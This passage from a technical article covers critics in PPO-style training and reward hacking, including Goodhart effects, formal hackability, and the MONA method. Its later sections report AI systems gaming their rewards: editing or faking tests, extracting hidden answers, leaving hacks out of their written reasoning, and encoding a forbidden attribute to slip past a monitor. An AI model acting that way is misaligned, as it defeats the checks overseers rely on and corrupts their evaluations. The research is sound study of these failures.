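Ordinary PPO did about as well as GRPO in both studies, as one would expect if PPO's critic adds little beyond a group average. The altered critics beat GRPO in every row. However, the two papers share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### The gap between better values and better scores

TPPO raised the average scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO, but its critic was only slightly better than a standard critic at the task it was designed for. To compare the critics fairly, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained each critic on the same answers. A standard critic with TPPO's loss had the right sign 50.70% of the time, and the TPPO critic 52.71%. A critic that still gets the sign wrong nearly half the time seems unlikely to have improved a model so much by assigning credit to the right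 steps.

Counting signs gives a change of 0.02 the same weight as a change of 0.9, which may understate the improvement. When the researchers kept only changes larger than their standard error, the gain was still only 2.8 points, up from 2.0. During full training, where each critic judged its own policy's answers, TPPO led by 4 to 7 points over the last four checkpoints. Some of that lead comes from PPO's decline, and the lead doesn't show whether the better critic produced the better policy or the better policy produced the better critic.

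Another explanation is the range of the critic's output. TPPO's values are always between 0 and 1, while a standard PPO critic can produce any number. If it predicts 1.1 for a state in a correct answer, the advantage is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and training discourages a token that was part of a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, examined nine checkpoints of a PPO critic and found that between 4% and 56% of its final scores lay outside the range 0 to 1. Over the last four checkpoints, the sign of the advantage agreed with the sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO than with PPO. Agreement on the direction of value changes improved far less. Bounding the critic's output could produce much of the gain in sign agreement even if the critic ranked states no better.

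TPPO's running sum can't explain all of its advantage over PPO. Wang and colleagues also trained PPO with TPPO's loss and a standard critic whose output stayed between 0 and 1, and it did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO. When they kept the running sum but went back to the squared-error loss, performance deteriorated early, so the sum helps only with the right loss. TPPO also made smaller policy updates, and its policy kept more of its randomness, so steadier training may account for part of the gain.

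### Why PPO can learn with a poor critic

PPO can work even if its critic ranks next steps badly. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the outcome. Like V(s) in the policy gradient theorem, this baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so errors in it only add noise.

For example, suppose the model chooses between two tokens with equal probability. One always leads to a right answer and the other always leads to a wrong one, so the state is worth 0.5. Let z be the log-odds of choosing the good token. The gradient factor for z is 0.5 when the model picks the good token and −0.5 when it picks the bad one.

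| Critic's value | Update after the good token | Update after the bad token | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (wrong) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | −0.9 × −0.5 = 0.45 | 0.25 |

On average, both critics push the model equally strongly towards the good token, but with the wrong critic, the model learns more from failures than from successes.

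An error in the critic's value increases noise proportionally more when the outcome is nearly certain. The average squared advantage is V(1 − V), which comes from the uncertain outcome, plus the square of the critic's error, where V is the state's true value. An error of 0.2 raises this average only slightly in a state worth 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.29, but triples it in a state worth 0.98, from 0.02 to 0.06. Since most states seem to have values near 0 or 1, a critic could help mainly by recognising when an answer is nearly certain to succeed or fail.

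The protection disappears when λ is below 1, because the advantage then includes the critic's values for later states. With λ = 0, a critic that valued the state after the good token at 0.4 and the state after the bad token at 0.6 would train the model to prefer the bad token.

Even with λ = 1, the argument holds exactly only for the first update after the model writes a batch. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* points out that when developers make several updates on the same batch, the critic's errors can change which tokens PPO clips. *Unlocking the Critic* collects 74 PPO-type runs. Training collapsed or diverged in 23 of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, but in only 8 of the 45 with a single update. None of those 8 were among the 25 single-update runs that used 1,024 answers per batch. The paper concludes that the instability usually blamed on critics comes from the way developers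 update the policy. The runs also differed in their starting models, rewards and length limits, so this uncontrolled comparison is only suggestive evidence.

### What critics rank well

Critics seem to do better at ranking whole attempts at a problem than at ranking single steps. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues trained a critic for 800 steps of PPO on about 563,000 answers marked right or wrong. They then gave it the beginnings of 1,024 answers to 128 problems and measured the probability that it scored the beginning of a right answer above the beginning of a wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5.

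| Tokens shown | Answers to any problem | Answers to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

At 256 tokens, the critic's scores reflect which problems the model tends to solve but almost nothing about the particular attempt. Scores like these can give a critic a high explained variance without helping it choose between steps. By 4,096 tokens, the critic can also rank attempts at the same problem. Many answers were complete by then, but it still scored 0.84 on the unfinished ones, although only 30 problems had both correct and incorrect answers still unfinished. On attempts from a wider set of policies, some finished and some cut off at the length limit, the critic scored 0.84, while ranking the shorter answer first scored 0.58, so the critic wasn't just preferring short answers. Among finished attempts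 alone, it scored 0.75.

This is consistent with the test with five next steps. Two long attempts at a problem may differ in many places, and by the end it may be clear that one will fail. Two next steps from the same state differ by a sentence and often have nearly the same value. A critic can therefore be accurate enough to tell the attempts apart but not the steps, for the same reason that a wide action gap tolerates larger errors than a narrow one.

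Some developers have kept the critic and changed the training around it. In 2025, Yu Yue and colleagues introduced VAPO, a version of PPO for long answers. It adjusts λ to the length of the answer, lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, and adds a loss that trains the model directly on its correct answers. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, VAPO scored about the same as PPO on the eight-billion-parameter model (37.6% against 37.5%) but lower on the smaller one (32.0% against 34.6%). They capped training answers at 8,192 tokens, so their comparison is a limited test of a method meant for long answers.

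### Using a frozen critic as the reward

A critic that can predict whether an answer is right could replace the program that checks answers. To test this in *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues froze their trained critic and continued training the policy without checking any more answers against solutions. They used the critic's score at the last token as the reward and its scores at earlier tokens as the baseline.

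The raw score didn't work as a reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. In a run with an earlier critic, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 points.

The researchers then corrected the score for length. With the corrected score as the reward, the policy's accuracy peaked at 29.2% on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, while PPO with real answer-checking peaked at 25.0%. Both figures are the best of many noisy evaluations. Adjusting for that lowers the 29.2% to 25.7%, still above the adjusted peaks of the study's other label-free runs. But by the end of the run, accuracy had dropped to 16.2%, below the 21.2% at which it started.

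The decline was hard to see from the training data because the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout. The form of the answers did change. The policy stated its result about twice per answer at the start and 68 times by step 250, and nearly all of its answers ran into the length limit.

Reducing the score to a yes or no prevented this. The policy received 1 if the corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising an already high score earned nothing more. This rule agreed with the answer-checker on 93.4% of 512 sample answers, and three runs with it stayed stable for more than 300 steps. In a separate evaluation on four tests, the policy from one of these runs averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with real answer-checking. Both started from a policy that already scored 40.0%, so even real answer-checking added only 1.8 percentage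 points.

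## What happens when the reward does not measure what was wanted?

In the frozen-critic study, a policy trained to raise a critic's score solved fewer problems at the end of training than at the start. The policy improvement guarantee did not prevent this because it covers only the reward the agent receives. If that reward is a proxy for what the designer wants, the agent can rank every state correctly by the proxy and still get worse at the real task as it earns more reward.

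### A loop in the junction example

Suppose the agent has a third action at S, called "Lap", which earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to S. The designer may have added it to keep the agent moving, but still wants only what the original rewards measure, so a lap is worth nothing to the designer.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that laps forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while going far and then on to C is still worth 8.1. If the agent starts with the policy "far, go", the greedy step switches it to lapping in one round of policy improvement, because a single lap followed by finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29. The agent then never leaves S. Its proxy return rises from 8.1 to 10, but the return the designer cares about drops from 8.1 to 0.

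The agent's values are all correct, so a more accurate critic or more thorough exploration would only make it more certain to lap. A shorter-sighted agent would do better, because lapping beats finishing when 1/(1 − γ) is greater than 10γ², which happens once γ passes about 0.867. At γ = 0.85, finishing is worth 7.2 and lapping 6.7, so the agent still goes to C. A small increase in the discount factor past the threshold therefore changes the outcome from the best possible to the worst.

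### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other. The bicycle agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained also circled, but it did so because of errors in its values, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's agent circled because the reward function encouraged it.

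Slides on the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues reproduce the mistake in a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 every two moves, and without discounting this eventually adds up to more than the 100. A potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal gives the same bonus for a step forward but subtracts 3 for a step back, so the round trip totals −2, as it did originally.

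The best-known case comes from the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect progress in the race.

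Such behaviour is compatible with Turner's argument that training need not produce agents that want reward. The agent steering the boat may have had no concept of a score. It only had to come across the lagoon during training, and the points then reinforced whatever it did there.

### Paying for means as if they were ends

The bicycle's bonus was a reward for something useful on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can perform with such a bonus, even a small one. Its example has three states. In the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the second state, the means, which has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the third state, the end, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The objective is the average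 reward per step.

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, so a full cycle averages 102 steps and the average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97. If the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1, cycling averages 105/102, or about 1.03, but staying at the means forever averages 5. The best policy for this proxy reward therefore stays at the means and never reaches the end, so its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

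The means has a high value because it leads to the end, and the designer mistakenly treated some of that value as reward. Adding value to the reward is harmless in potential-based shaping because the agent loses a state's potential when it leaves that state. In this example, the agent collects the added reward again on every step it stays.

Programs that learn a reward from people's choices can mistake value for reward even when nobody designs them to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare two possible moves from the same state, judging each by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. A common learning method assumes that people judge by reward alone. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. If people compare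 longer sequences of moves, it learns a mixture of reward and value. The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and useful intermediate states are easy to stay in.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

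J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if one policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. If no two policies differ in this way, the pair is unhackable, and an agent never lowers its true return by increasing its proxy return. Two policies may still have the same proxy return when one has a higher true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result for the owner above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

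The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can also choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The original junction example, without the lap, shows why if the proxy keeps the reward of 10 at C but drops the rewards of 2 and 1.

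| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| far, stop | 0.9 | 0 |
| near | 2 | 0 |
| far, go | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| far, then go 10% of the time | 1.62 | 0.81 |

The proxy never reverses the true order of the first three policies. But it ranks the last policy above the near policy, which is truly better.

In general, suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward ranks all policies equally. Then some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. At the start of each episode, an agent can choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest to their highest values. Every other policy therefore has the same true return as one of these mixtures and the same proxy return as one of them. If the two mixtures have different λ, a mixture between them ranks above the policy by one reward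 and below it by the other, which makes the pair hackable. In the table, the near policy matches λ = 0.15 by true return and λ = 0 by proxy return, and the 10% policy lies between the two. An unhackable pair must therefore give the same λ by both returns for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

This proof uses agents that can toss a coin and remember the result for the whole episode. Skalse and colleagues extend it to agents that randomise separately in each state. They also show that considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

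"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable when compared with everything people care about. The paper also acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of proxy and true rewards as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if no training run would find that policy. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would rank solving climate change below cleaning a plate, but this matters little because the robot is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. The theorem shows that a guarantee against hacking is nearly always impossible, but it doesn't measure how likely hacking is or how much harm it would do.

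### How the outcome changes as optimisation increases

We can study the range between no training and perfect optimisation by having the junction agent choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's value under the best policy for the proxy and T is a number called the temperature. At a very high temperature the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, and at a temperature near 0 it almost always takes the action with the highest value.

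| Temperature | Probability of lapping at S | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| very high | 0.33 | 3.57 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 6.20 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.16 | 6.18 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 8.85 | 4.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 9.65 | 1.48 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

At first the agent mainly learns to avoid going near and stopping, which raises both returns. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by lapping instead of going far, which lowers the true return. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

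The true return can drop suddenly. In 2022 work described by Skalse and colleagues, Alexander Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of their plots, the true and proxy returns rise together until the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. A more capable agent can cause this shift because it finds kinds of behaviour that a weaker agent misses. Good results from a weak agent are therefore poor evidence that the same reward is safe for a stronger one.

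Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same pattern in language models in 2022. They treated one reward as the true "gold standard", trained a reward model to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true score rose and then fell, and that the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

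A made-up example shows how a mostly accurate reward model can produce this curve. Suppose a program generates n answers and returns the highest-scoring one. For 999 answers in 1,000, the score equals the answer's true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining answer is worthless, with quality 0, but contains a phrase that earns it an enormous score. The average quality of the chosen answer is 1.52 with 10 answers and 2.27 with 100. It falls to 1.19 with 1,000 answers and to practically 0 with 10,000, because at least one of them almost always contains the phrase. A test on 100 random answers would probably have found no errors in the reward model.

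### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it in small decision problems. They generated grids, trees and random environments of many sizes, drew a true reward and proxies at varying distances from it, and gradually increased how strongly they optimised each proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Real proxies aren't drawn at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a designer's reward will fail, but it shows that these drops aren't limited to specially built examples.

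"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true return and then lower it. The paper represents each policy by its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of visit counts. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy return may lower the true return.

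A designer who knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy can work out when to stop optimising. Moving at an angle φ to the proxy can't lower the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. The rate at which the proxy return rises is proportional to cos φ, so the designer should stop once that rate drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

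The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as the return under any reward within θ of the proxy could fall. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule also depends on knowing θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer believes, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In the junction example, even stopping at the perfect time gives a true return of only 6.18, the best in the table, while going straight to C gives 8.1.

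### Training with an uncertain reward

A designer can also tell the agent that the reward may be wrong. Suppose the agent in the junction example believes a lap is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Lapping forever is then worth 10p on average, so the agent finishes unless p is above 0.81. A more cautious agent would maximise its return under the worst reward it considers possible, and would finish even if it were 99% sure that a lap was worth 1.

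Karwowski and colleagues derive a cautious training objective for all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. It subtracts a penalty for the part of the visit counts that doesn't point in the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with θ. Caution lowers the agent's return when the proxy was right. If laps really were worth 1, an agent that finished would get 8.1 instead of 10. Caution also helps only if the rewards considered include the true one. An agent that assumed a lap was worth either 1 or 2 would keep lapping.

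### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Another remedy is to start with a policy that behaves acceptably and limit how far training can move it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a base policy. Hacking occurs when the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

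This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. With the random agent as the base policy, the agent at temperature 1 isn't hacking, since its true return of 4.85 is above the random agent's 3.10, but the agent at 0.5 is. The example also shows that a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. Their correlation is 0.99 over the random agent's steps, because they differ only on laps, but the best policy for the proxy has a true return of 0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves, for its setting, that the best policy for the corrected reward does no worse than the reference policy.

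Developers of language models often subtract a penalty of β × log(new probability / old probability) from the reward for each action, where β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the junction agent initially goes near 98% of the time, goes far 1% and laps 1%, and always goes on at B. Switching entirely to far or to lap makes that action a hundred times as likely, so the agent incurs a penalty of 4.6β each time it takes the action. An agent that goes far incurs the penalty once, and its total is 8.1 − 4.6β. An agent that laps incurs it on every lap, and its total is 10 − 46β. Going near gives a total of about 2. Of these three policies, going far is the best for any β between about 0.05 and 1.3.

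The penalty works well here because the hack requires repeating an unusual action. It would fail against a hack that takes a single step. If an action at S immediately earned 10 for nothing useful, and the starting policy took it 1% of the time, that action would incur the same penalty as going far, and no β would make the agent prefer far. The penalty also applies to any large change, good or bad, so a β that is too high prevents improvement. Above 1.3, the agent stays with near and a return of 2.

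### Reward hacking in coding models

Many of the best-documented recent cases come from programming, where automated tests stand in for a correct program. In the training tasks described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers copy a public code repository, reset it to a date before a fault was fixed, and reward the agent if its repair passes hidden tests. An agent can earn the reward by changing or deleting tests, by writing code for the particular test inputs, or by ending the program early with a signal that it succeeded. It can also search the environment for the original repair, and may then submit good code without having solved the problem.

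*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a reason why training would encourage shortcuts in science problems too. When reward depends only on the final answer, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and a lucky guess earns as much as a derivation. The paper presents this as a conjecture that no controlled training experiment has yet tested.

Such evidence is hard to get for the leading models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that their training recipes are secret, so the effect of reward optimisation can't be isolated. One comparison within a single model family suggests that further reinforcement learning may increase exploits. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a benchmark of tool use found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning. The survey warns against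 inferring a general effect of scale from such rates, since they depend on how easily a model can inspect the tests and on what the researchers count as an exploit.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to reward hacking in all four small models tested. The researchers told the models about three ways to cheat, in prompts that ranged from requesting cheating to forbidding it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. In a second experiment, the prompt didn't mention cheating, but the models had learned about the test environment from synthetic documents. All four hacked again. The models' written reasoning often left the hack out, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed many hacks. The rate of concealment was about 30% for two Qwen models and nearly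 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

Anthropic studied reward hacking in its own production training in a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites that paper as evidence that hacking can persist under prompts that explicitly prohibit it. In the 2026 paper's own coding experiment, a model learned to define a fake version of the testing function that always reported success. Under the training prompt, 49.8% of its responses did this while giving a wrong solution. Adding a regularisation method called PPR to the training, with the reward unchanged, suppressed the hacking under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy. The experiment measured only this known exploit, so it wouldn't show whether the model had switched to another exploit.

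Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

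| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

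METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. It partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. METR says that if a later model cheated much less, it might have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it, and that tests before release couldn't show which.

### MONA

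Penalizing each hack that someone notices does nothing about the hacks that nobody notices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that doesn't depend on noticing them. It targets multi-step hacks, in which an early action earns no improper reward but sets up a later action that does.

MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward, as if γ were 0, so later rewards can't influence earlier actions. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action seems for the future. The agent can therefore learn long plans only if their steps look good to the overseer in advance, and it gains nothing by preparing a trick whose payoff the overseer doesn't foresee.

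Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small Gemini model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model was rewarded in the first step for writing valid, correct tests and in the second for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The reward rules for each step were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the reward for passing the tests could influence how the model learned to write them.

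In another test, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed the nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality made its decisions much worse, which showed that it relied on nationality. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected it.

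The summaries also had to pass a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentions were rewarded, and the model still hid the information. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it may not have learned the code in order to evade the monitor.

A third experiment varied how far ahead an agent looks. The agent was meant to push one block into a hole on a small grid, after which a camera would see the block and end the episode. An agent that obstructs the camera first can push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, while agents with longer horizons were more likely to obstruct the camera. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that short-sighted training made drops in true return less severe. When Farquhar and colleagues added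 noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good results without hacking.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. This requirement rules out some of the most convenient ways to automate approval, including sampling continuations, as VinePPO does to value each step.

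MONA would not by itself fix the lap example. Suppose the overseer's approval for an action equals the discounted value of the next state for an agent that goes on to C. Going far then earns 0 + 8.1, and a lap earns 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29, so the agent laps. Each lap earns too much reward without any earlier step to set it up, and the overseer would have to recognise this and lower its approval by more than 0.19. The same applies to a program that writes out the expected answers to the tests it has been shown. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't help with such single-step hacks, but argue that they are usually easier to detect.

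The method also reduces performance, because it gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand along with the bad ones. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent that needed their approval before every move would probably not have learned it. The reward in Go is exactly right, so the method would have had no benefit to offset that loss. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought those systems' hacks could do only limited harm, and they advised developers to improve monitoring first.
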